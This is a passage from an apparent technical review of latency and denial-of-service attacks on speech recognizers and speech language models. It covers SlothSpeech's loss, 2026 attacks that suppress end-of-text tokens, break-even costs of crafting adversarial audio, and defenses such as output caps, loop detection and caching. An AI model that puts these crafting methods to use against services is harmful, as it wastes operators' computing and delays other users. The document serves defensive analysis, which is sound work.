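Whisper-small inserted 38 times as many words as Qwen3-ASR 1.7B. Output was capped at 440 tokens for the Whisper models and 256 for the models with a language model as decoder, which could explain a factor of at most about 1.7. The Granite models looped too, so a language model does not prevent loops by itself. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the Granite loops to how strongly those models compress the audio. Loops accounted for less than 2% of insertions by wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recognizer, which fits the view that loops arise in autoregressive decoders.

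It is hard to tell from these counts how many clips looped. Whisper-small's loops contain about 44,500 words, but if every loop ran to the cap, roughly 100 of the 26,470 clips could account for all of them. Likewise, on Indian-accented speech without any gaps, large-v3 inserted 495 words in 511 clips, and the 213 that came from loops could all be from a single clip. The 95% confidence interval for that group's word error rate is wide, from 9.5% to 43.5%, as one would expect if a few very long transcripts largely determined the average.

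### Retries at higher temperatures

OpenAI's program for running Whisper tries to repair loops by decoding the window again at a higher temperature, which takes more computing time. At temperature 0 the decoder always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), while at higher temperatures it draws tokens at random, which gives less probable ones a better chance. Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists six default temperatures: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The program starts at 0 and moves up the list as long as the window's transcript fails either of two tests.

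One test divides the length of the text by its length after compression. Repeated words compress very well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests a loop. The other test fails the transcript if the average log probability of its tokens is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%.

On the idealized GPU, Whisper large takes about 0.1 seconds to decode an ordinary window and 0.43 seconds for a loop that runs to the limit. If the first attempt loops and the second gives a normal transcript, the window takes about 0.5 seconds in total. If all six attempts loop to the limit, it takes about 2.5 seconds, or 25 times as long as an ordinary window. This worst case is usually unlikely because random sampling tends to break the repetition.

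A clip can also trigger all six attempts with a transcript of normal length, if the decoder gives the tokens low probabilities. The window then takes five to six times as long as usual. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* reports that these repeated attempts can slow Whisper by up to a factor of six. Deepgram sells a competing recognizer, but the figure matches the number of temperatures Whisper tries.

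OpenAI has twice changed when the retries happen. *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* skipped them when the model classifies a window as containing no speech, since that classification does not depend on the temperature. This also skipped the retries for loops over silence. *Bugfix* later limited the exception to windows that fail the probability test, so a loop over silence again triggers retries.

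An operator can switch the retries off, but the loops then stay in the transcript. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* tried this with four Whisper models on a news broadcast. The output became the same on every run, but repeated text replaced more than half of the broadcast. Another default setting may help explain so large a loss. It gives the decoder the previous window's text as context, so a loop in one window can carry over into the next.

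Barański, Zolkepli and Ginjala and their colleagues all measured Whisper without retries, so their loop rates are for the model alone. OpenAI's program, which retries, would leave fewer loops in the final text but spend more time on each. Many operators don't use that program. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a widely used server for language models that can also run Whisper, offers none of the tests that trigger a retry. It therefore decodes each window only once, however long the loop.

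### Sponge examples

The first attacks designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible were inputs that Shumailov and colleagues called sponge examples. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarizes the two weaknesses they proposed to exploit. The first is that some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero when its inputs add up to a negative number, so an input that makes fewer neurons output zero reduces this saving. The second is that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process.

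Attackers made sponge examples by searching for inputs that take a model a lot of energy or time to process. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to do this search for images. The first is a genetic algorithm, which evolves a pool of random images over many generations and works even without the model's weights. The second is gradient descent, which requires the weights. In the paper's experiments, simple images with uniform surfaces were about as effective and took a fraction of the computing time to make.

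The largest effects were on models that process text. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues raised energy and latency about thirtyfold on language models whose weights they had. In the same work, a single input slowed Microsoft Azure's translator 6,000-fold, raising its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

An attacker gains little from the zeros when a Transformer recognizer runs on an ordinary GPU, because dense matrix multiplication takes the same number of operations whatever the numbers are. The attacker can gain far more by making the output longer. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list two attacks from 2022 that made a decoder run for more steps, one on translation systems and one on image-captioning systems. SlothSpeech applied the same idea to speech recognition.

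### SlothSpeech

SlothSpeech is a white-box attack on the recognizer's running time. Running time has no gradient that gradient descent could follow, so Haque and colleagues replaced it with a loss based on the end-of-text token:

L = ‖δ‖ + c · [(1/n) · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) + qₙ]

Here δ is the perturbation, c is a weight set to 1, and ℓᵢ is the score of the end-of-text token at step i of the n decoding steps. Lowering the average of these scores makes the decoder less likely to stop at any point. At the last step the end-of-text token has the highest score, so the loss also includes qₙ, the probability of the runner-up token at that step. The attacker wants to raise qₙ until the runner-up overtakes the end-of-text token. If the attacker minimizes L, the qₙ term should therefore have a minus sign, but the published formula has a plus.

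After each round of gradient descent, the attacker counts the tokens in the new transcript and keeps the audio that has produced the most so far. Haque and colleagues ran 100 rounds per clip. Only a penalty in the loss limits the size of the perturbation, which they compare with random noise instead of reporting in decibels. The perturbations were about as large as the noise, but that is weak evidence of whether a listener would notice them.

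They tested Whisper and two older Transformer recognizers, Speech2Text and Speech2Text2, on three speech datasets. The table gives averages for the version of the attack that penalizes the perturbation's total energy. The last column is the added latency divided by the number of added tokens.

| Recognizer | Collection | Tokens, before and after | Latency in ms, before and after | ms per added token |
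|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | LibriSpeech | 22 → 1,001 | 218 → 8,722 | 8.7 |
| Speech2Text | OpenSLR | 91 → 1,001 | 932 → 8,767 | 8.6 |
| Speech2Text | VCTK | 22 → 1,001 | 242 → 10,091 | 10.1 |
| Whisper | LibriSpeech | 23 → 43 | 376 → 637 | 13.1 |
| Whisper | OpenSLR | 22 → 37 | 376 → 600 | 14.7 |
| Whisper | VCTK | 18 → 32 | 308 → 499 | 13.3 |
| Speech2Text2 | LibriSpeech | 24 → 153 | 567 → 10,722 | 79 |
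| Speech2Text2 | OpenSLR | 24 → 316 | 893 → 16,101 | 52 |
| Speech2Text2 | VCTK | 18 → 261 | 720 → 12,704 | 49 |

The paper's headline 40-fold rise in latency is for Speech2Text and depends on the output cap that Haque and colleagues chose. They set it at 1,001 tokens, and every attacked LibriSpeech clip reached it. At 8.7 milliseconds per added token, a cap of 448 would have limited the rise to about 18-fold, and a cap of 256 to about tenfold. On OpenSLR, latency for the same recognizer with the same cap rose only 9.4-fold, because its transcripts of the unaltered clips were already four times as long as those for LibriSpeech.

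Some of those unaltered transcripts were probably accidental loops, since at least one reached the cap. Random noise could also cause loops. On VCTK it raised Speech2Text's average from 22 to 33 tokens, the increase expected if about one clip in a hundred had run to the cap.

On Whisper, 100 rounds of optimization nearly doubled the transcript's length and raised latency by a factor of 1.7. The longest transcript of an attacked clip in any test had 441 tokens, so none reached the cap of 1,001. Haque and colleagues call Whisper more robust but do not explain why. Its much larger and more varied training data may help, but the attack may also have needed more rounds than the 100 they tested.

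Latency grew almost in proportion to output length for Speech2Text and Whisper. A straight line through Whisper's two LibriSpeech averages gives a latency of about 75 milliseconds plus 13.1 milliseconds per token. For the longest transcript in that test, at 151 tokens, the line gives 2,058 milliseconds, and the longest measured latency was 2,068 milliseconds. This agrees with the earlier estimate that the time per token stays nearly constant when the decoder keeps a cache.

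Speech2Text2, by contrast, took about 23 milliseconds per token on unaltered LibriSpeech clips and about 70 on attacked ones. A decoder without a key-value cache would slow down like this, but Haque and colleagues do not report whether this one had a cache. The LibriSpeech figures are also hard to reconcile. A second version of the attack, which limits the loudest sample, produced an average of 430 tokens instead of 153 but almost exactly the same latency. For the tests on OpenSLR and VCTK, they lowered the cap to 500 because longer outputs overloaded their GPU.

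### Speech language models

Cheng and colleagues applied the same principle to speech language models in an attack published in August 2026. These models compose a reply, so there is no correct transcript to compare its length with. They ran up to 200 rounds per clip and stopped early if the output reached 1,024 tokens, a cap they set because their computing resources were limited.

Their loss has four parts. The main part lowers the score of the end-of-text token and puts exponentially more weight on later steps, where the model is more likely to stop. It ignores steps at which this score is zero or negative. A second part estimates the expected length of the output from the stopping probabilities,

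E[L] = Σₜ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₜ₋₁)

and pushes it towards the cap. Here pₜ is the probability that the model stops at step t if it has not stopped before. A third part raises the scores of the three most likely tokens at each step, and the last keeps the encoder's representation of the altered speech close to that of the original.

The rise from 198 to 942 tokens mentioned earlier was on LFM2.5-Audio, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 87% of the attacked clips reached the cap. On Fun-Audio-Chat, which has 8 billion, the average output grew from 214 to 920 tokens, and 84% reached the cap. These figures imply that even the failed attempts, which stayed below the cap, produced unusually long outputs averaging almost 400 tokens. The text of the answers changed little, and most of the added output was silence after or between stretches of speech.

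The elaborate loss was only slightly better than a simpler attack that just lowered the end-of-text scores. The simpler attack reached 857 tokens on the smaller model and 870 on the larger, about 90% of the increase the elaborate loss achieved. When Cheng and colleagues removed the end-of-text part from their own loss, the share of clips that reached the cap fell from 84% to 12%. Removing any other part lowered that share by at most five percentage points. Without the part that preserves meaning, however, the quality score of the answers fell from 4.75 to 3.92 out of 5.

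Cheng and colleagues measured output length, the share of clips that reached the cap, answer quality and peak GPU memory, but not latency. Memory rose only slightly. On the larger model, their results table shows an increase from 20.3 to 21.9 gigabytes. Their text gives 17.3 gigabytes for the unaltered clips, but the table also lists 20.3 for random noise, which suggests that the higher number is right. If the time per token stays constant, the outputs would have taken four to five times as long to produce. This estimate is based on SlothSpeech's timings on other models, and nobody has confirmed it for these.

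The perturbations were very quiet. No sample changed by more than 0.0001, which is about three steps of the 16-bit format most programs use to store sound, if the audio uses the common scale from −1 to 1. Such fine detail is easy to destroy, and MP3 compression weakened the attack. Perturbations made for one model also rarely worked on another, with only 7% to 13% of clips reaching the cap.

The harm from a long output also depends on the server. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, report that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving systems for language models, which they attribute to system-level optimizations. The operator still has to compute the extra tokens, but a well-designed server can do so without making other customers wait. Neither Haque and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on other requests on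 a busy server, so their results show how much computation one request can take, not whether the attack denies service to others.

### When an attack pays for itself

An attack meant to waste an operator's computing makes sense only if it wastes more computing than it takes to craft. The published latencies for SlothSpeech on Speech2Text allow a rough estimate of when that happens. If each of the 100 crafting rounds takes as long as transcribing the finished clip, 8.7 seconds, plus the same time again to compute the gradient, crafting takes about 1,740 seconds. Each submission of the clip takes the operator 8.5 seconds longer to transcribe than the original, so the attacker breaks even after about 205 submissions.

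This is an upper estimate, because the early rounds produce short transcripts and take much less time, and an attacker could stop as soon as the transcript reaches the cap. If that happened after 20 rounds, about 40 submissions would be enough. The estimate assumes that the attacker and the operator use similar hardware, and it leaves out fees. At $0.006 per minute of audio, 205 submissions of a ten-second clip would cost about 20 cents.

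The same reasoning gives a general formula. With R rounds and an amplification factor A in time, the number of submissions needed is

2R / (1 − 1/A)

A longer output increases both the damage and the computation needed to craft the clip, so a very large amplification factor barely lowers the break-even point. With 100 rounds, the attacker needs at least 200 submissions to break even, however long the transcript. A small amplification factor makes the attack much less efficient. Whisper's factor of 1.7 gives a break-even point of about 490 submissions, although crafting the clip takes only about 127 seconds. For Cheng and colleagues' attack on the smaller speech language model, 200 rounds and an assumed factor of 4.7 give about 510. To lower the break-even point, an attacker mainly has to use fewer rounds per clip or make one perturbation work on many clips.

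Finding an accidental loop requires no gradients. At the 3.7% rate that Barański and colleagues measured, someone who ran Whisper large-v3 on non-speech recordings would find a loop in about one file in 27. That search takes about 27 transcriptions, while SlothSpeech used 100 rounds of gradient descent and on average less than doubled Whisper's output. The comparison is uneven, however, because Barański and colleagues do not report how long the loops were, and a loop found this way has no carrier speech to make the clip seem ordinary.

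### Plain requests for long output

*NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless-looking instructions for pointless and impractical tasks can be enough to make text-based language models produce excessive output. Chen, Li and colleagues started with examples written by people, used several language models to produce more, and found that the prompts worked on a wide range of open and commercial models. Crafting such prompts takes almost no computation and requires no access to the model's weights.

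This approach has much less scope against a recognizer, whose job is to write down the request. A recorded request for a list of every number up to a million should yield a transcript of about a dozen words. A speech language model might carry out the request, so Cheng and colleagues also tried two existing text-model attacks on their speech models. The output grew to between 496 and 608 tokens, two and a half to three times the normal length, and 29% to 48% of the clips reached the cap. They consider this approach largely ineffective. It is weaker than their own attack, but it avoids the up to 200 rounds of optimization per clip that their attack needs. They did not test the plain instructions that Chen and colleagues used.

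Recognizers that use a language model as the decoder fall between the two cases. Ginjala and colleagues had to instruct the Granite models in writing to output only the exact transcription, and then removed any conversational text around it in post-processing. A model that needs such an instruction might also respond to a spoken one, but none of these studies tested that.

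## Limits that keep the cost of serving bounded

An operator can't know in advance how long a transcript will be, but can cap the computation used to produce it. Each safeguard below limits a different part of that computation, and most also degrade the transcripts of some non-adversarial recordings.

### Duration and request rate

A limit on duration takes almost no computation, because the server applies it before running any model. The server should count the decoded samples, since the length stated in a file's header can be false. For Whisper, the limit roughly caps the number of windows. Ten minutes of audio fill 20 windows, which would take about 2 seconds on the idealized GPU with ordinary speech and 8.5 seconds if every window's transcript ran to 448 tokens. People with long recordings, such as lectures or court hearings, have to split their files, and a badly placed cut can garble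 the words around it.

An attacker can split files too, so the operator also needs a limit on how much each account submits. A limit in minutes of audio would treat 1,800 one-second clips the same as one half-hour recording, even though Whisper's padding makes the clips take 1,800 windows and the recording takes only about 60. *Whisper-Flash* (2026) speeds up Whisper by drafting several tokens at once for the model to check. It made decoding 4.02 times as fast for clips of 20 to 30 seconds but only 2.28 times as fast for clips under 5 seconds, because faster drafting doesn't reduce the encoder's fixed work, which takes up a larger share of the time on short clips.

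Setting the limit in windows instead of minutes closes this gap. The limit still hurts an archive that uploads a backlog in one night, and an attacker can get a larger total allowance by using many accounts.

### Removing non-speech

A speech detector like the one in WhisperX can discard the parts of a recording in which nobody talks. According to Bain and colleagues, running it takes much less computation than running a recognizer. It leaves fewer windows to transcribe and removes much of the noise and silence that set off repetition loops. With WhisperX, the number of repeated five-word sequences fell from 221 to 189 on TED talks and from 131 to 75 on a set of YouTube videos.

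*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) tested the WhisperX detector on three collections of environmental sound. Whisper large-v3 alone produced text for 47% of the clips on average, and the detector cut this to 5.24%. The detector rejected none of the speech in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Lowering the threshold on Whisper's own no-speech signal from 0.6 to 0.5 only reduced the average to 46%. Using a list of commonly invented phrases to filter the output also helped little, and it saves no decoding because the decoder has already produced the text.

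Speech is harder to detect in recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that slurs speech, than in audiobooks. *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) uses a speech detector only to choose where to cut these recordings and keeps every segment, because the detector may find no speech at all in them.

Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, describe a captioning system at Warner Bros. Discovery that rechecks rejected audio for speech. It runs four detector passes, each more permissive than the last, on whatever the previous pass rejected. It then uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the remaining fragments contain a word, and a second detector to check Gemini's answer. On 60 hours of television, the system missed 19.1 of every 1,000 words, compared with 28.8 for WhisperX. The study did not test the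 stages separately, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the extra passes.

The extra passes add to the computation needed for serving. The first pass took about half a minute of computing per hour of television, and all four together took about three minutes. Gemini judged 22,384 fragments, or about 370 per hour. An attacker could raise that number by sending long files full of ambiguous sound.

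Removing non-speech does little against an attack on a spoken carrier clip. The altered clip still contains speech, so the detector lets it through.

### The output cap

An output cap works regardless of what the audio contains, and counting tokens takes almost no computation. However, the cap gives less protection for shorter clips. At about 3.3 tokens per second, 30 seconds of speech produces about 100 tokens, so a cap of 448 allows about 4.5 times the normal output. A 2.4-second clip produces about 8 tokens, so the same cap allows about 56 times the normal output.

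Running time grows by a smaller factor, because even the short clip needs a full encoder window. On the idealized GPU, running to the cap would take about 4.2 times as long as normal for the full window and about 27 times as long for the short clip.

A cap that grows with duration evens this out:

cap = a + b · T

Here T is the length of the clip in seconds, b is a generous speaking rate in tokens per second, and a is an allowance for short clips. With b at twice the normal rate and a at 20 tokens, a 2.4-second clip could produce at most 36 tokens and a full window 218. In the worst case, the short clip would take about 2.6 times its normal time and the full window about 2.1 times.

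Muller and Roberts (2026), in *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR*, ran into the problem by accident while testing Whisper-small on recordings of Mandarin speakers with dysarthria. The recordings averaged 2.4 seconds, and with a flat cap of 200 tokens, the decoder fell into loops and the character error rate reached 103.57%. They then scaled the cap to duration, banned repeated sequences and switched to beam search, and they report a corrected rate of 77.57% for the model without further training. A small flat cap would have been simpler but would have cut off the longer clips.

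The cap was one of three changes made at once, so its share of the improvement can't be determined. A cap limits how much text a loop adds but doesn't prevent the loop from starting. On a very short clip, that limit can make a large difference to the error rate.

A tight cap is most likely to harm fast talkers and speakers of languages that the tokenizer breaks into many small pieces. An operator can reduce this harm by setting b for each language based on the fastest speech in its own traffic, and by marking as incomplete any transcript that reaches the cap.

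### Loop detection and repair

A loop detector can stop the decoder well before the cap. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026), a system for transcribing clinical interviews, stops decoding when tokens repeat eight times in a row. A single-token loop that began at token 30 would end by about token 38 instead of token 448. The system then resumes from an estimated point in the audio, up to four times per chunk of about 30 seconds. It samples the new tokens at random, because greedy decoding from nearly the same context would produce the same loop again.

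Mishra and colleagues' captioning system checks for loops after decoding. It flags a phrase of up to 15 words only if it occurs at least six times in a row, so a speaker who says "no no no" doesn't trigger it. It also applies other tests, such as how much of the transcript the repetition fills. A single character repeated five or more times also counts as a loop. Songs go to a separate transcriber that is instructed to keep every repetition sung. A crowd's chant could still be mistaken for a loop.

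The system entered production in late August 2026, but the published counts come from a test run on 100 programmes. The detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, or 0.61%. The system decoded each one again from the original audio, raising the temperature in steps as Whisper does, and 37 then passed. For the other 18, it searched for a place to cut the segment so that both halves would pass. If no cut worked, it kept the original transcript, so a failed repair never deleted words. Nobody labelled the segments by hand, so the numbers of missed loops and false alarms are unknown.

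Loops were rare, but some repairs took a lot of work. The search tried 156 cuts for the 18 segments, with a median of 7 and a maximum of 29 per segment. If each cut requires decoding two halves, that is up to 312 decodings, or about 3.5% of the original number, for 0.2% of the segments. Mishra and colleagues list this variable amount of computation as a limitation. Hostile traffic would make it worse. The repair needs its own limit on decodings because an attacker who can reliably trigger the search makes the operator decode pieces of one segment dozens of times.

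Catching loops also improves accuracy. Zolkepli found that one Malay version of Whisper turbo looped on about 1% of clips, and that excluding those clips lowered its word error rate on real Malaysian speech from 60.7% to 33.9%.

An attacker who knows that a detector looks for repeated text can add a term to the loss that rewards varied text. The transcript would then run to the cap without looking like a loop. The cap limits the damage from such an attack, and detection still saves computation on accidental loops.

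### Repairs inside the model

Several groups have tried to change the model itself so that it outputs less text that nobody spoke. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's activations on noise for which the model produced text with those on noise for which it correctly produced none. They identified the main directions in which the two differ and removed them from the activations at one decoder layer, a step they call projection. The "gated" version first decodes normally and applies the projection only if Whisper estimates at least a 5% probability that the clip contains no speech.

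In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder instead. Their simpler method adds a fixed vector to the encoder's activations. The other shifts ten features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. They compared both methods with Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that switches off or retrains a few attention heads in the decoder.

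The table gives results for Whisper large-v3. The first column of figures is the share of city-noise clips from UrbanSound8K for which the model produced text. The other two are word error rates on the easier and harder parts of LibriSpeech.

| Version | Text on noise | Errors, easier speech | Errors, harder speech | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.1% | 4.06% | 5.87% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
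| Projection, gated | 2.7% | 6.17% | 6.57% | same |
| Projection, always on | 0.9% | 12.95% | 13.13% | same |
| Unmodified | 96.0% | 2.11% | 4.02% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Fixed vector | 90.2% | 4.11% | 6.73% | same |
| Sparse features, last layer | 30.7% | 2.38% | 4.87% | same |
| Calm-Whisper, heads off | 24.1% | 3.57% | 5.98% | same |
| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.19% | 4.13% | same |

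The two studies have different baselines partly because they define a rejected clip differently. Aparin and colleagues count a clip as rejected only if Whisper assigns a high probability that it contains no speech and also has low confidence in its text, while the other study requires only the first condition. Comparisons within each study are reasonably fair. Retraining the heads reduced accuracy the least. Gated projection removed nearly all the invented text, but it also discarded 2.86% of the easier speech clips and 1.40% of the harder ones as noise. It decodes a clip a second time whenever the gate opens, which adds computation for the clips that should need the least.

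Damage to recognition in other languages may not show up in English results. Shifting the sparse features raised the character error rate on two Chinese datasets from 9.3% to 42.9% and from 10.5% to 39.3%. Aparin and colleagues suggest the autoencoder had probably seen no Chinese speech in training.

These methods target invented phrases, which are mostly short, so they save the operator little computation. Zolkepli's retraining of large-v3 shows that teaching the model to output nothing for noise doesn't necessarily stop loops. He trained it on noise with empty transcripts and on recordings of people actually saying the commonly invented phrases. On real recordings without speech, the share of transcripts with invented words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, but the share with loops fell only from 0.8% to 0.5%. The word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1%. Another model in his comparison,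 trained to output nothing when there is no speech but without recordings of the phrases being spoken, produced empty transcripts for 58% of clips that contained genuine repetition.

To suppress repetition loops, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 clips prone to them and changed one part of Whisper large-v3's decoder at a time. Intervening on one of the decoder's 640 attention heads suppressed 78.1% of the loops. Replacing one layer's cross-attention output with values from a clean recording resolved 76%. Changes to self-attention or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. The result suggests that a repair may take very little computation, but a test on loop-prone clips can't show how the change affects ordinary speech. A white-box attacker could also optimize a new perturbation against the repaired model, so an operator would still need the cap.

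### Time limits and stored results

An output cap applies to each decoding attempt separately, so six attempts that all loop can still take 25 times as long as an ordinary window. A time limit can cover all the attempts together. On the idealized GPU, a limit of 0.55 seconds per window would allow one full loop followed by a normal retry, and would stop the six-attempt case after about a fifth of the time it would otherwise take. Real servers are slower, so an operator would have to set the limit from measured times.

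A time limit on each transcription should increase with the length of the recording and measure computing time rather than elapsed time. Otherwise, honest users can lose their transcripts when the server is busy, which may be the attacker's goal. If the server doesn't return the part it finished before reaching the limit, that work is wasted, and a customer's program that automatically resubmits the file can waste the same amount again.

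The operator can store each finished transcript with a hash of the audio, a short fingerprint that changes if any sample changes. If the same file arrives again, the server looks up the stored text and returns it. This removes the attacker's cheapest strategy, which is to resubmit the same clip. The break-even estimates assumed that one clip could be sent to the service hundreds of times, but with stored results only the first submission takes significant computing.

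The attacker can get around this by changing one sample by one step, which takes no effort and would rarely disturb the attack. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would catch this, but a customer might then receive the transcript of a similar recording with different words. Sharing stored transcripts across accounts also creates a privacy problem, because a very fast reply reveals that someone else has already submitted the file. Separate stores for each account avoid this but produce fewer matches.

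### Load and waiting time

The effect on capacity follows from a short formula. If a share p of requests takes k times as long as normal, the total load becomes

1 + p(k − 1)

times what it was. With 1% of requests at k = 40, the factor that Haque and colleagues reached on Speech2Text, load rises by 39%. At their factor of 1.7 for Whisper, it rises by 0.7%. A Whisper server with a cap of 448 tokens and no retries has a worst case of about 4.2 on full windows, which adds 3.2%, while six looping attempts at k = 25 would add 24%. The formula assumes that the attacked requests replace ordinary ones. If they come on top of normal traffic, 1% more requests at k = 40 add 40%.

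Waiting times can rise much faster than load. For a server that handles requests one at a time, in order, with random arrivals, queueing theory gives the average wait as

λ · E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared processing time, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. The square makes a few very long requests count heavily. Take a server that is busy 60% of the time with requests of equal length. If 1% of them become 40 times as long, the average wait grows about 41-fold. At k = 4.2 it grows by 23%, and at k = 1.7 by 3%. A cap therefore protects other customers' waiting times even more than it protects total capacity.

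Batching already increases throughput by making users wait longer. The measurements in *Whisper-Flash* imply that ordinary greedy decoding processes about 52 seconds of audio per second with one clip at a time and about 231 with 32, a 4.4-fold gain. A batch of 32 clips therefore takes about seven times as long as one clip alone, and every user waits that long if the server returns all the results together.

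In such a server, one long transcript delays the whole batch. If 1% of clips are lengthened and each batch holds 64, then 47% of batches contain at least one lengthened clip. With 100 tokens for a normal clip and 448 for a lengthened one, the average batch would run for about 265 steps instead of 100, although the total number of tokens rises by only 3.5%. Replacing each clip as soon as its transcript ends avoids most of this delay, and may help an operator who still uses fixed batches more than any of the detectors would.

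### Who pays for the extra tokens

Under per-minute billing, the operator bears the cost of an over-long transcript. If computing normally costs 20% of the price, a clip that takes 4.2 times as long to process costs 84% of what the customer paid, and one that takes 25 times as long costs five times the payment. If 1% of all requests ran at k = 40, computing would rise from 20% to about 28% of income. The operator therefore has a financial reason to install caps and loop detectors. It also needs a minimum charge per request, because a one-second clip takes up a whole encoder window but would otherwise bring in only a thirtieth of the income from a clip that fills it.

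Billing by output token moves the loss to the account holder. This deters attackers who use their own accounts, because they pay for the damage. But a business that transcribes voicemail or uploads from strangers would pay for attacks made by others. If the output runs to 448 tokens, the business would pay 4.5 times the normal output charge for a full window of audio and 56 times for a 2.4-second clip. The operator earns money on those tokens, so it has less reason to prevent them. Such a business should set its own output cap if the service allows it, or compare the length of each transcript with the length of the audio and dispute charges for the excess. The operator still bears the cost of discarded attempts if the bill counts only the tokens in the final transcript.

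## Crafting adversarial audio with the model in hand

An attacker who has the recognizer's weights can estimate the crafting cost of a clip in advance. Each round of gradient descent runs the model forwards and backwards, and from time to time the attacker checks whether the attack has worked. The total is

R · k · (F + B) + C · D

where R is the number of rounds, F and B are the costs of a forward and a backward run, C is the number of checks and D is the cost of the decoding in each check. The factor k is the number of versions of the clip that go through the model in each round. It is 1 for an uploaded file, but one attacker used more than 700 for a clip that had to survive a loudspeaker and an unknown room. If only some attempts succeed, dividing the total by the success rate gives the cost per working clip.

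### What one round takes

Training a network takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it. For each multiplication of activations by a weight matrix in the forward run, the backward run needs one multiplication to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and another to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker doesn't change the weights and can skip the second multiplication. The backward run then takes about as much arithmetic as the forward run, so a round of the attack takes about twice as much as a forward run alone.

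The attention scores are an exception because the model multiplies activations by other activations, and the attacker needs the gradients of both. These multiplications make up 16% of the encoder's arithmetic in Whisper large, so a round takes about as much arithmetic as 2.1 forward runs, or 5.6 trillion operations per window.

The decoder adds little to a round. The attacker already knows the text used in the loss, whether it is the target phrase or the correct transcript that the attack is meant to spoil. The decoder can therefore score all the tokens in that text in parallel, as it does in training. A ten-token phrase adds less than 1% to the round's arithmetic.

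To check for success, the recognizer generally has to generate its transcript one token at a time. On the idealized GPU from the earlier estimates, a round on Whisper large takes about 19 milliseconds and generating ten tokens takes about 9. Generating 100 tokens takes 93 milliseconds, about five times as long as a round, so an attacker with a long target phrase has good reason to check only occasionally.

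If every token of the target phrase, including the end-of-text token, is the most probable one in the parallel pass, greedy decoding will output exactly that phrase, so the attacker doesn't need to run it to check. With beam search, the attacker has to run the search, because it may still return a different transcript. SlothSpeech also needs a full decode in every round, because its loss depends on the text the model actually outputs. With CTC and greedy decoding, the check takes almost no extra computation, since the forward pass has already produced the label probabilities for every frame.

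The backward run also needs memory. During ordinary transcription, the GPU can overwrite each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. To compute gradients, it has to keep the inputs to the nonlinear functions, the queries, keys and values, and the attention scores. For a full window on Whisper large at 16-bit precision, the scores from the 20 attention heads take about 90 megabytes per encoder layer, and the other results take about 35. Over 32 layers, the total is 4 gigabytes, while all the model's weights take 3.1. Attention software that recomputes the scores instead of storing them reduces the 4 gigabytes to 1.1. An attacker who is still short of memory can recompute other results too, which adds at most one extra forward run per round.

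Training a speech recognition model takes much more memory than attacking it, so a GPU that is far too small for training may be large enough for an attack. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every number it adjusts. That adds 3.1 billion numbers when training Whisper large, but only 960,000 in an attack on a 30-second clip, because the attacker adjusts only the clip's 480,000 samples.

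### Timings from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour to craft one adversarial clip against DeepSpeech on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They allowed up to 5,000 rounds per clip, which works out to about 0.72 seconds per round if all 5,000 were used. Processing ten clips at once cut the time to a few minutes per clip, although they then had to fine-tune each clip separately.

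Their main experiment paired each of 100 clips with ten target phrases. At an hour per pair, that takes 42 days of computing, or about four days if the pairs are run in batches of ten. Batching probably helped this much because DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which processes frames in order and does little work at each, so a single clip leaves much of the GPU idle. Whisper's encoder processes 1,500 positions in parallel, so batching should help it less.

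Some carriers need more rounds than others. Carlini and Wagner ran 20,000 rounds to get five-second clips of classical music transcribed as target phrases. At the same speed, that would take four hours per clip. The perturbations were also louder, averaging −20 dB compared with −31 dB for speech.

They used more computation to make the perturbations added to speech quieter. The ordinary CTC loss keeps strengthening characters that the recognizer already transcribes as the attacker wants, which adds noise for no benefit. In a second stage, they fixed which character each frame should produce and stopped strengthening a character once it scored higher than the alternatives. This lowered the average perturbation level from −31 to −38 dB, but the resulting clips worked reliably only against greedy decoding.

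In 2022, Olivier and Raj timed their attacks on Whisper medium using an A100 GPU. An untargeted attack of 200 rounds took two minutes for a typical utterance, or 0.6 seconds per round. A targeted attack of 2,000 rounds took about 25 minutes, or 0.75 seconds per round. The targeted attack checked the transcript after every round, using a beam size of five, which may explain the extra 0.15 seconds per round.

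Arithmetic accounts for only a small part of these times. A round on Whisper medium takes about 2.8 trillion operations, which the idealized GPU would finish in 9 milliseconds. If the software used 32-bit numbers and none of the A100's faster matrix units, the rated peak would be about 20 trillion operations per second and a round would take 0.14 seconds. The rest of the published time is probably overhead, so better software could make the attack much faster than the published times suggest.

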